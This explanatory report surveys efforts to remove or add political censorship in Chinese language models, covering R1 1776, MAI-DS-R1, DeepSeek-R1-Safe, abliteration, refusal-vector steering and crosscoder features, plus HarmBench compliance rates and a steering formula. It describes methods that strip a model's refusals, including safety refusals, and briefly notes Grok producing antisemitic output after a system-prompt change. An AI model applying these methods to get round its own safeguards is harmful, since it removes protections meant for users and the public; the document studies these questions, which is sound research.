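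In one error, R1 1776 described the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 marked both statements as false. Qin's activism began with the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and he signed the charter but did not write it. R1 1776 may have learned the usual details of Chinese dissidents' lives from its training without learning enough about Qin's. That would be a different failure from censorship, and a reader who trusted the model because it was "uncensored" could easily miss it.

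The judges had to choose one answer from each pair, so the percentages don't show how many answers contained errors. The researchers also don't report any human check of the verdicts. In a further comparison, GPT-4.1 rated R1's answer as closer than R1 1776's to the answer from o3-mini-high, another OpenAI model, 70 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that R1 1776 may still be biased, but this follows only if o3-mini-high's answers are neutral.

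If adding a few words to the start of R1's reasoning is enough to get an answer, and often a better one than R1 1776's, then retraining probably helped mainly by making the model answer everyone by default, without users having to know to add those words.

### Microsoft's two sets of examples

Microsoft wanted its version, MAI-DS-R1, to answer political questions more freely and refuse dangerous ones more often. GitHub (2025), which Microsoft owns, made it available through its model service on 17 April and said the model gave access to "previously restricted information".

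Microsoft trained MAI-DS-R1 on about 350,000 multilingual examples, developed in-house, on topics where people had reported bias. To train the model when to decline, it added 110,000 safety and non-compliance examples from Tulu 3, an openly published training collection from the Allen Institute for AI.

Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, a longer version of the model card, states that DeepSeek-R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets. It does not explain how Microsoft got usable answers on censored subjects from a censored model, though the experiment by Naseh and colleagues shows that this is possible. If R1 generated the answers without outside sources, the political examples contained no facts that R1 lacked, and the training changed only when and how the model used information it already had. Any slant in R1's answers could also have passed into the new model unless Microsoft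 filtered it out.

Microsoft compared the original R1 with both retrained models. The table shows the main results.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on blocked topics answered (%) | 30.7 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Satisfaction with those answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| General knowledge, MMLU (%) | 86.7 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| School mathematics in English, MGSM (%) | 97.2 | 96.8 | 97.6 |
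| School mathematics in Chinese, MGSM (%) | 88.0 | 79.6 | 90.0 |
| Programming, LiveCodeBench (%) | 53.1 | 48.4 | 63.2 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded, final answer (%) | 44.1 | 48.1 | 20.9 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded, reasoning (%) | 39.4 | 32.5 | 13.4 |

The first two rows come from 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. The card's summary states that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3% of samples", but judging by the results, it must mean "unblocked". The two retrained models are level on this measure. They differ on the satisfaction score, which measures how well an answer addresses the question. R1 1776 evidently gave a fair number of uncensored replies that were less to the point. The score does not measure whether answers are true, and Microsoft wrote both the training examples and the test.

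R1 1776's largest loss in general ability was in Chinese. On school mathematics, it scored 8.4 points below R1 in Chinese, solving 21 fewer of the 250 problems, but only 0.4 points below R1 in English. Perplexity's English benchmarks could not have detected this loss. Neither company explains it, and MAI-DS-R1, which also had multilingual training, did not show it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that R1's censorship is not just a surface layer over a neutral model, and side effects like this one fit that view.

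MAI-DS-R1's gain in programming may not reflect better programming ability. Microsoft limited each reply to about 8,000 tokens, which would favour a model that reasons more briefly.

### The effect on dangerous requests

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which DeepSeek introduced the model, had warned that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its safety protections. The paper rated R1's safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o's.

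Microsoft tested R1 1776 and R1 on 320 queries from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a model should decline. In their final answers, R1 1776 complied with 48.1 percent of the queries and R1 with 44.1 percent. The difference is 13 queries, which is small enough to be due to chance. Perplexity's training seems to have removed the political censorship without much effect on safety refusals, which were already weak. Perplexity reports no safety test in R1 1776's model card.

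MAI-DS-R1 complied with 20.9 percent of requests, less than half R1's rate. Just over half of that improvement came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which make up a quarter of the test. Compliance with those requests fell from 75 to 26.3 percent. On chemical and biological threats, R1 complied with 35.7 percent of requests, R1 1776 with 42.9 percent and MAI-DS-R1 with 14.3 percent. Even after the extra training, MAI-DS-R1 still complied with 38.5 percent of cybercrime requests.

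Microsoft scored the reasoning separately because a model can write dangerous material in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. R1 1776 did better than R1 on this measure. But Microsoft's software failed to read R1 1776's reasoning 67 times, compared with 26 for R1, and the card does not explain how Microsoft scored those cases.

These results show that a developer can remove political refusals and strengthen safety refusals in the same model. Microsoft did not publish a version trained only on the political examples, so it is unclear from these results which part of the training had which effect.

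### The cost, and the debt to open research

Retraining needs far more data than abliteration, which uses no example answers. Perplexity used 40,000 answers with reasoning, and Microsoft used 460,000 examples. Retraining also needs far more computing power. R1's weights alone take up about 1.3 terabytes at the precision both companies published, and training a model takes several times more memory than storing it. Naseh and colleagues consider post-training a model of this size beyond the resources of academic researchers. Perplexity also had a large stock of real questions from users who had agreed to their use, which most outsiders lack.

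Some combinations of methods take less work. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tests abliterating a model and then lightly fine-tuning it to repair the damage. It also tests fine-tuning on data that encourages honesty about unrelated subjects, so the developer doesn't have to write any political answers.

Both companies started from weights that DeepSeek had published and retrained them using standard fine-tuning. Microsoft added the Tulu 3 data and tested the result on public benchmarks. Neither company mentions refusal directions, activation steering or any other study of the model's internals in its published account. The two best-known decensored models are therefore good evidence that open weights and published training methods help people remove censorship, but they don't show that interpretability research does.

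Perplexity released R1 1776's weights under a licence that allows commercial use, but it didn't release the training data. In *Open Source*, a thread on the model's discussion page, the user WebWeaverWraith asked for the dataset and training scripts. Someone replying speculated that ethical issues would prevent the data's release. Without the data, outsiders can't trace an error such as the one about Qin Yongmin to its source or repeat the training on a newer model.

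### Two models left behind

Microsoft retired MAI-DS-R1 from its cloud service on 27 February 2026 and suggests replacing it with any DeepSeek model in its catalogue, which would mean going back to models without this retraining. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, the *Microsoft AI* page shows no provider for MAI-DS-R1 since 12 December 2025. Microsoft has since turned to a reasoning model of its own. MAI-DS-R1 was trained on outputs from other laboratories' models, but *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) stresses that the new model was not.

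R1 1776's status is less clear. In July 2025, the automation company UiPath's *Release notes* (2025) still recommended it as a supported Perplexity model. The reseller BazaarLink's page *R1 1776* lists it as retired on 1 May 2026, but this covers only BazaarLink's own service.

People who downloaded either model can keep using it, but both are retrained versions of the original R1 and share its knowledge cutoff, which OpenRouter lists as July 2024. Their retraining doesn't carry over to later Chinese models, so anyone who wants a decensored version of a newer model has to collect the answers and pay for the training again, or settle for a cheaper edit.

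## The view that open research helps people evade censorship

People can make these cheaper edits because researchers have published the methods. Cyberey and Evans defend publishing their steering method in their paper's ethics statement. They accept that it works equally well for good and bad purposes. A dissident could use it to read censored material or communicate with other dissidents, and a criminal could use it to make a model write phishing messages. A company could use it to make its own model stricter for children and less strict for business customers.

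Cyberey and Evans believe that understanding censorship and being able to control it is a net benefit, and they hope more researchers will work on it. Their main concern is that if this knowledge stayed out of the open literature, companies and governments could still have it and might use it in ways that harm society. They add that publication helps users who can't afford to train or acquire an uncensored model. They don't estimate how many dissidents or criminals would use the method, so their case depends on this unequal access between ordinary users and powerful institutions.

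### Other defenders of openness

Wang and Göksel go further in *AI Alignment Is Censorship*. Wang studies digital surveillance and online censorship, and Göksel is an engineer who works on language models. They count any deliberate suppression of content by a state or company as censorship, including safety training, though they don't object to all of it. In their view, AI safety researchers worry about powerful models and dangerous users but neglect the companies that make the models and the states that influence them. They want funding for research on measuring and circumventing censorship in AI models, building on the long fight against internet censorship. They also fear that a chatbot in the United States might one day refuse to help someone who urgently needs abortion care.

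Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian version of this view without endorsing it. In this version, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) are a kind of "freedom insurance" that guarantees access to information, just as virtual private networks let people reach blocked websites. Criminals use both, but a libertarian might accept that in order to keep a way around censorship.

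The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) makes a more practical case. Its mid-2026 newsletter recommends open-weight models to activists under surveillance because they can run the models without sending their questions to anyone else. HRF also trains dissidents to use AI agents. It warns that GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may repeat Communist Party propaganda. An activist could therefore run an open-weight model privately and still get censored answers.

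The most prominent recent defence of open weights is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues from competition, cost, security and customers' control over their own systems, and has little to do with censorship. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Microsoft and Perplexity, which both made decensored versions of R1.

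The argument that open research helps people evade censorship rests on four premises: censors can get the skills they need without published research, users and small developers can't, anyone with a copy of a model's weights can alter that copy after the censors have, and published methods reveal what a model withholds.

### Whether censors need the papers

Ball and Hackemann point out that governments can recruit top technical talent and pay for large amounts of computing. Governments can also order companies to do the work. In slides about Chinese chat services, Ablove and colleagues note that companies such as WeChat have spent years developing targeted censorship techniques, and that trained refusals may be too unreliable for strict information control. Keyword filters and lists of banned subjects are much older than research on refusal directions, so withholding that research would leave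 them in place.

The premise is weaker for censorship trained into a model's weights. Lin's *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* quotes Alibaba's description of Qwen2's post-training, which includes direct preference optimisation. Academic researchers published this method in 2023, and it trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Open research therefore helped Alibaba carry out the kind of training that outsiders now want to undo.

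However, Chinese companies already have these methods and could probably develop more. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports a Silicon Valley consensus that the best open Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones. Companies that capable are unlikely to depend on outsiders for every new way to train a model to refuse. The premise is more convincing for future papers than for past ones.

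### What small developers gain

Lin, who made deccp, is the clearest example of someone who benefited from publication. Lin credits the technique to Arditi and colleagues, links to explanations by other developers and says the code is based mainly on another public project. Lin calls their own grasp of linear algebra "patchy at best" and the code "mostly cut-and-pasted from smarter people". Repeating the edit on another Qwen2 model requires changing only a few variables. Lin would probably not have discovered the refusal direction in a weekend without the published work.

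But people could also get a less censored Qwen2 without abliteration. Alibaba had released the base model, the version from before post-training, and other developers had fine-tuned it into a chat model called Dolphin. Lin's impression, which was not based on a count, was that models of this kind showed little or no sign of Chinese government alignment. On the benchmark Lin used, the 7-billion-parameter Dolphin scored 0.4115, slightly below both Lin's edited model and Alibaba's chat model. Someone willing to accept a slightly lower score could have used Dolphin to avoid much of the censorship without knowing anything about refusal directions.

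Only one person needs to know how to edit a model, because everyone else can download the result. Ordinary users' lack of skill therefore matters less than the premise suggests, and each published method can reach far more people than understand it. However, Hugging Face hosts both R1 1776 and Lin's model, and Ball and Hackemann report that Chinese authorities blocked the site in 2023, so the people with the most to gain from a decensored model may find it especially hard to get one.

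### Who makes the last change

A developer that publishes weights gives up control of the copies. Microsoft and the other signatories list this among the risks of open weights, because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. For someone trying to remove censorship, it is the main benefit. DeepSeek could not stop Perplexity from retraining R1 into R1 1776, and Perplexity can't control what others do with that model. Perplexity's Hugging Face page for R1 1776 lists 11 further fine-tuned versions and 12 quantized ones, which store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

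Removing refusals can't supply facts that a model never learned. But *Refusal Steering*, a paper from Multiverse Computing, reports that a Qwen3 model that refused 92 percent of sensitive questions still had substantial knowledge of the subjects, including several points of view. The paper argues that it would be extremely hard to remove a topic completely from the enormous datasets used to train modern models.

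The premise also holds only if companies keep releasing weights. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop them, but says it has so far accepted the risk. In a July 2026 speech, Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for "security and controllability". Companies can withhold weights for commercial reasons too. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, which Webster thinks was probably for business reasons. It resumed releasing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8.

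Webster doubts that officials see open models as a way for dissidents to threaten the party. Anyone trying to reach many people online in China faces identity checks and surveillance, and running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. If he is right, the government tolerates open weights partly because decensoring does little to weaken its control at home. Evasion would then mostly benefit people outside China, and a few inside who have the hardware and are willing to take the risk.

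### Finding out what a model hides

Lin published the refused questions because there was surprisingly little public work on how Chinese models handle sensitive subjects. One was about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found chained in a hut in rural China in 2022. Lin first heard of the case when another AI model suggested it as a question. In English, Qwen2 refused to answer, but in Chinese it told a story about a woman called Liu Qiao'er who resisted an arranged marriage in the 1930s. A reader who didn't know about the real case could easily have believed it.

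Lin discovered this by asking the same question in two languages and having Claude translate and check the answer, without examining the model's activations. The China Media Project and Naseh and colleagues likewise exposed hidden reasoning and answers by controlling the first words a model writes. Interpretability could add a more direct measurement. Cyberey and Evans found that a prompt's position along their refusal vector correlated fairly well with how strongly the model refused it, so the vector might also help detect censorship. So far, though, fairly simple questioning has produced many of the clearest examples.

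Even people who have a model's weights can't see all of its censorship. Wang and Göksel point out that the makers of DeepSeek and Llama don't disclose how they selected their training data, and that almost no one could afford to check those choices by retraining a model. They also expect censorship to pass from one generation of models to the next, since companies train new models on text that older ones generated. A full check would require open training data as well as weights, and few open models come with both.

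### What papers, data and weights each contributed

Three projects show how much published research adds once the weights are available.

| Project | Starting model | Method | Main data | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deccp, 2024 | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Published refusal-direction method and adapted public code | About 95 refused questions, checked by hand | Code, questions and edited weights |
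| R1 1776, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning | 40,000 user prompts with answers and reasoning | Retrained weights |
| *Refusal Steering*, 2025 | Three Qwen3 models | Refined version of published steering methods | Mostly public prompts, including Lin's | Evaluation code |

All three developers needed open weights, but not all of them needed interpretability research. Perplexity made R1 1776 with ordinary fine-tuning, on a scale that Lin couldn't have paid for. Without the interpretability papers, Lin would have had to find another method or give up.

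Open data has helped researchers outside the project that produced it. Cyberey and Evans used Lin's questions to study thought suppression, and the Multiverse researchers used them to compute steering vectors. R1 1776 has contributed less in this way because Perplexity kept its training set private. With that dataset, a small developer could have tried the same training on a smaller model without writing thousands of answers.

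*Refusal Steering* also makes it possible to compare the effects of better data and better methods. The researchers first used the simple difference of averages, then a refined version that takes account of how much ordinary activations vary:

v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the difference between the average activations for refused and answered prompts, with each prompt weighted by how clearly the model refused or answered it. Σ measures how the activations of answered prompts vary, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose refused and answered prompts differ on average by 3 in each of two numbers. Among answered prompts, the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 9 and 1. If we ignore λI, the formula divides each difference by its variance and gives (0.33, 3). The direction relies mostly on the second number because a difference of 3 in the first is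 common even among prompts the model answers.

The researchers tried both methods on an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using two sets of prompts. The smaller set contained 1,141 questions about China. The larger one had about 5,200 prompts and also covered mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation. An AI judge counted state-aligned answers as refusals.

| Method | Prompts used to find the direction | Political questions refused (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
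|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | 92.4 | 99 |
| Simple difference | Smaller set | 33.2 | 81 |
| Refined method | Smaller set | 47.4 | 90 |
| Simple difference | Larger set | 58.8 | 92 |
| Refined method | Larger set | 23.8 | 99 |

The simple difference and the smaller set together removed most of the political refusals. This brought the refusal rate to the 30 to 40 percent that the researchers considered a reasonable target, since some of the test questions could be seen as incitement to insurrection. Only the refined method and the larger set together reduced political refusals further while preserving the safety refusals. The researchers did not measure whether the new answers were true, so the table supports claims only about refusals and deflections.

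Open weights contributed most to decensoring, because none of these projects could have modified a model without them. Open data helped people find censorship, compare models and build better edits. Interpretability papers let people remove refusals with far fewer resources and, in at least one large model, more selectively. The case for openness is therefore strongest for open weights and more modest for interpretability research.

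### The reply that censors can read the same papers

A censor's engineers can read everything Lin read. Cyberey and Evans concede that their method can strengthen censorship as easily as weaken it, and they tested both. When they set the method to full refusal, the average probability of refusing harmless instructions rose from 3 percent or less to at least 93 percent in six of the eight chat models.

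A model that refuses nearly everything is of little use to a censor, who needs it to answer questions on other subjects. DeepSeek and Alibaba can already train models to refuse selectively, so steering gives them less new ability than it gives users who cannot retrain a model. This is the best answer to the objection, but it assumes that censors would use the papers only to make models refuse more. They could also study how people remove censorship, then train models whose censorship is harder to detect or remove.

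Chinese censorship does seem to have become more sophisticated. In February 2026, the China Media Project recalled that a year earlier developers had thought even the worst Chinese models capable only of "half-baked censorship", and said mounting evidence pointed to a much more sophisticated approach. The timing doesn't show that engineers learned from decensoring research, since China also introduced its stricter national standard during that year. But an edit that works on today's refusals may be much less useful on a model trained to give the official line smoothly instead of refusing.

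## The view that published alignment research helps censors

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Ball, a doctoral researcher in AI, and Hackemann, a political scientist, argue that this research has given censors a set of tools and keeps improving them. Their paper is a position paper, so its evidence comes from journalism and other people's studies, not from new experiments. It won an award at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's leading conferences, according to *The other side of AI safety* (2026), a statement from their university, LMU in Munich.

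### Whose values

The argument starts from a standard definition of alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. The definition doesn't specify which humans, and the same training can produce safety refusals or political ones. If researchers find a way to make safety refusals more reliable, a censor can use it too.

Ball and Hackemann worry about manipulation as well as censorship. State-aligned answers fit their definition of manipulation, which is influencing people to one's own advantage, often without their knowledge, for example by training a model to distort facts.

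All alignment suppresses or alters some output, so Ball and Hackemann need a test for misuse. They accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. A refusal to discuss Tiananmen meets the first condition. Their main example of private control is Elon Musk, who publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's model, Grok.

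Both conditions depend on what a developer suppresses and for whom, not on the training method, so a researcher can't make a method safe to publish by designing it only for legitimate refusals.

Most of the paper's detailed evidence on governments concerns China. Ball and Hackemann also cite reports of state intervention, or of attempts to build models that follow the government's agenda, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. In the United States, they point to the Trump administration's pressure on companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. They add that one government's rules could spread abroad, because a company that wants to sell in a large country might apply that country's restrictions to all its users rather than pay for separate regional versions. They offer no case of an AI company doing this.

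### Three stages of control

Ball and Hackemann divide control over a model into three stages and rate what each demands of someone who wants to misuse it.

| | Filtering the training data | Post-training | Control while the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pre-training process | The model's weights | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
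| Technical skill | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Filtering training data is the most thorough method of censorship because it keeps information out of the model altogether. A list of banned words can remove many mentions of an event, but removing a viewpoint takes a trained classifier, which language models have made easier to build. The Chinese state also supplies approved text. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models.

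During post-training, a developer can choose raters who share its ideology and brief them carefully. Ball and Hackemann point out that methods based on written principles are easier to redirect, since rewriting the principles takes less work than collecting new ratings. Their examples are Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written policy before it replies. They don't show that a censor has used either method, though China's internet regulator announced plans in 2024 for a chatbot based partly on Xi Jinping's political philosophy.

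The last stage, the system prompt, takes the fewest resources to change and is the hardest to control precisely. Musk's company apparently changed Grok's answers this way. Some of the changes, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", led the model to praise Hitler and make antisemitic remarks.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they poorly fit some of the methods described earlier. Abliteration changes the weights permanently with very little compute, and activation steering requires the weights but no retraining. The table therefore overstates how much compute someone with the weights needs to censor a model or remove its censorship.

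Ball and Hackemann write that post-training changes a model less deeply than pre-training does, and that people can train the changes away or get around them. Alignment research contributes most to post-training, so outsiders can partly reverse the control a censor gains from that research.

Ball and Hackemann also explain that they concentrate on the original developers because these reach millions of people, whereas third parties who fine-tune models have few resources and limited reach. This applies equally to people who remove censorship, because a decensored copy helps only those who hear of it and choose it over the original. The paper's section on opposing views discusses jailbreaks but not people who download a model and retrain it. The paper therefore shows that alignment methods can serve censors, but it doesn't weigh this against how the same methods help people evade censorship.

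### Remedies that need more openness

Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They cite reported suicides linked to chatbots with missing or faulty safeguards, and the help that an unaligned model could give criminals and terrorists. They also expect the stakes to rise as AI systems act with less human oversight.

Ball and Hackemann propose that developers disclose their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They want standard tests for political bias and suppressed information that cover many countries and do not require a developer's cooperation. They call for competition among many models, so that users who find one censored can switch to another. They also want people to be taught to recognise manipulation, and researchers to write more honestly about how others could misuse their work. They criticise ICML for guidelines that let authors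 use a stock sentence when the ethical impacts of their research are well established.

None of these remedies involves withholding papers, and several require companies to disclose more than they do now. Someone could accept the whole argument about misuse and still favour open publication.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit done without the developer's help. The researchers wrote 100 questions on subjects sensitive to China and measured how far each model's answers departed from those of a group of comparison models. DeepSeek-R1 departed from the group in all ten categories of question, but it did not do so on 100 sensitive questions about American politics. Most of the comparison models were Western, so the method can show that a model is unusual but not that it is wrong.

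Such tests could also help a censor. If someone published a list of questions on which a model departs from the official line, its developer would know what to correct in the next round of training.

The remedies work least well under heavy state censorship. Ball and Hackemann concede that oversight fails when the state is the malicious actor. Competition does little for people whose government bans the alternatives. Ball and Hackemann also note that even in democracies, the law may not stop a private company from slanting its own model, and in the United States the First Amendment might partly protect doing so.

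### R1 retrained to refuse more

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University used DeepSeek-R1's weights to make DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a model that avoids political questions. Reuters' *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring* reports that they trained it on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Perplexity had already used the same weights to make R1 1776, which answers political questions. DeepSeek apparently had no part in DeepSeek-R1-Safe, just as it had none in R1 1776.

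Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the page that accompanies the code, describes how the model was trained. The developers first wrote examples in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". Each example contained a safe reply and the reasoning that led to it. They trained the model on these examples, then adjusted it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference training. Finally, they tested its safety and general ability.

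The first part of the training closely resembles Perplexity's work on R1 1776, which also paired sensitive prompts with reasoning and answers. The two differed in what the examples taught the model to do.

Huawei said the model was nearly 100 percent successful against common harmful content, a category that included toxic speech, politically sensitive material and incitement to crime. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, reports that the tests covered 14 kinds of threat. When testers disguised their requests through role-play, invented scenarios or coded text, success fell to about 40 percent. The overall figure was 83 percent. If Huawei simply averaged the results across all prompts, about 72 percent of the test must have consisted of undisguised requests:

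100w + 40(1 − w) = 83, so w ≈ 0.72

A test with more disguised requests would have given a much lower overall score. The gain also looks smaller when compared with other models' scores. Huawei reported a lead of 8 to 15 percent over models that included the original R1, which implies that R1 scored between 68 and 77 percent. Microsoft's tests had shown that the model Huawei and Zhejiang University were adding to already censored heavily. The published figures don't separate political questions from the rest, so they don't show how much political censorship the new training added.

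Huawei said the training reduced general performance by less than 1 percent. According to Jackson, the tests covered knowledge, mathematical reasoning and writing about hypothetical situations. All the results come from Huawei, as the first results for R1 1776 came from Perplexity.

The R1-Safe developers' page cites no papers, but it names RLHF, which researchers developed in the open literature from 2017. Training on written safety reasoning also resembles OpenAI's deliberative alignment, although this does not show that the developers copied it. The page mentions neither refusal directions nor activation steering. R1-Safe is therefore evidence that published training methods help censors, but not that interpretability research does. R1 1776 is likewise evidence that published training methods help remove censorship, but not that interpretability research does.

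The sources of an earlier project, which also used the name DeepSeek-R1-Safe, are better documented. In March 2025, researchers at the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom retrained R1 and six smaller models that imitate it. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites American research as a reason for the work. In that research, a team from a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts from the public HarmBench collection on R1, and all 50 attacks succeeded.

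China Unicom fine-tuned the models on about 50,000 examples. Some dealt with subjects such as discrimination and the infringement of rights, and others preserved the models' reasoning. Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on a Chinese safety benchmark with 31 categories of risk. On the multiple-choice questions, which test whether models can identify risky content, the full-sized R1 improved most on "inciting separatism", with accuracy rising 72 percentage points. In the part that measures refusals, it improved most on sexism, with its refusal rate rising 69 points.

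The average refusal rate across all seven models rose only from 60.5 to 68.9 percent. The paper's summary gives this increase as 18.39 points, but its averages differ by 8.39. The models had already refused most questions in the "violation of values" category, which left little room for improvement there. Programming scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points.

This project supports Ball and Hackemann's argument better than Huawei's does. Western researchers exposed a weakness in R1's safety refusals, and a Chinese company responded with training that also made the model better at flagging separatism. One round of fine-tuning could teach a model both to decline sexist requests, which is legitimate by Ball and Hackemann's definition, and to suppress peaceful arguments for Tibetan independence, which is misuse. It is unclear from the results how much of the change was misuse, because the category's name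 doesn't indicate whether the separatism questions concerned violence or peaceful advocacy.

### Steering towards refusal

A censor can use interpretability to make a model refuse more, just as someone trying to evade censorship can use it to make a model refuse less. Cyberey and Evans set steering to full refusal (λ = 1) and gave each of their eight chat models 300 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection, as well as safe questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones. A separate model estimated how likely each reply was to be a refusal. The table shows the average probabilities before and after steering, with the results of steering away from refusal on harmful requests for comparison.

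| Model | Ordinary instructions, towards refusal (%) | Safe questions that look dangerous, towards refusal (%) | Harmful requests, towards compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 1 → 100 | 39 → 100 | 94 → 2 |
| Gemma 7B | 2 → 100 | 34 → 100 | 94 → 2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 → 47 | 32 → 84 | 97 → 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 → 93 | 7 → 96 | 92 → 11 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 3 → 98 | 27 → 100 | 76 → 3 |
| Qwen 7B | 2 → 99 | 18 → 100 | 94 → 16 |
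| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 → 100 | 4 → 98 | 91 → 6 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 1 → 69 | 2 → 64 | 66 → 7 |

At the same nominal strength, steering removed most refusals in all eight models but added them less consistently. Qwen2.5 7B went from refusing almost no ordinary instructions to refusing all of them, while Llama 2 7B still answered about half. Cyberey and Evans do not explain the difference. A higher strength (λ) might have added refusals as consistently as steering removed them, so the table supports the comparison only at the strength tested.

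Cyberey and Evans could also increase thought suppression. When they pushed the 7-billion-parameter imitation of R1 along the vector for skipped reasoning, it became more likely to close its reasoning section immediately. They measured this from the model's next-token probabilities.

A censor wants a model to refuse only on chosen subjects, which is harder than making it refuse everything. The Multiverse Computing researchers tried this in *Refusal Steering*. Subtracting a vector had removed most political refusals from an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so they added the same vector instead. They then asked the model about politics around the world, including whether Britain's National Health Service was collapsing, and compared the results with those from 100 general prompts.

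The model refused 25 percent of the political questions before steering. The researchers could raise this to almost 50 percent with little effect on the general prompts, and to 72 percent with a modest increase in general refusals. When they pushed for 100 percent, the model refused most of the general prompts too and became largely unusable.

The vector came mainly from questions about China, yet it increased refusals about European politics, so it evidently affects more than Chinese censorship. This makes it imprecise for a Chinese company's purposes. A refusal rate of 72 percent would also fall well short of what the national standard requires for questions a model must refuse. A company could probably do better with a vector built from the questions it wanted to block, but the researchers didn't test this.

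They suggest improving the method by choosing the prompts more carefully or by adding a gate that turns the steering on only for certain kinds of prompt. A gate has to recognise the forbidden subject, and a company that can do that reliably could block the question without steering the model.

### Steering towards the official line

Interpretability could be more useful to a censor if it made a model give state-aligned answers instead of refusing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) demonstrated this while developing a way to find differences between models. A crosscoder is a program that learns a dictionary of features from the activations of two models. Each feature is a pattern that becomes active on related pieces of text. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one of the models could use, which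 made the differences easier to find.

Researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found a feature in Qwen that they labelled "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced something like propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature, and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. They repeated the test on 30 prompts at several strengths, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge. Strengthening the feature moved the answers closer to the party's position, weakening it moved them away, and the text stayed coherent. Narrower features covered particular claims, such as China's sovereignty over Taiwan.

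They found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model. That model is built on Qwen3-8B, however, so it is only partly an independent check.

Two further results limit the method's value to a censor. When the researchers strengthened the feature and asked about other countries, the model began to write about the Chinese Communist Party anyway. Steering along the feature had almost no effect in Llama. A developer could use this method to strengthen a slant that a model already has. But the experiment gives no reason to think it could install the slant in a model that lacks one, so a censor would still have to do that through training.

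The same technique also exposed a restriction the researchers had not expected, a feature in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. An auditor could use the method to look for hidden controls, as Ball and Hackemann recommend, although most of the differences it finds have no clear effect on what a model writes.

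### What a censor can do without the research

A government that controls the services its citizens use has simpler ways to censor AI models than these. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that it can ban models it dislikes, as China has done with Western ones. It can also order companies to write hidden instructions or filter the output, as DeepSeek does on its chat service. *Financial Times* journalists probably saw another such filter when the Chinese model Yi-large replaced a finished answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal.

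*DeepSeek-R1* reports that adding DeepSeek's risk control system raised the model's safety from moderate to superior. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* reports that the version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not differ from the comparison models on questions about China. Instructions or filters on DeepSeek's own service could explain part of the gap between the two services, but they can't explain all of R1's censorship, because other researchers have found it in the downloaded weights.

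This reply works for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but less well for open-weight models, which people download without the filters. If a government wants its official position to reach people who run a Chinese model in Berlin or Nairobi, the company has to train that position into the weights, and alignment methods are the most practical way to do so. Those users can change the weights, but many will keep the model as they received it.

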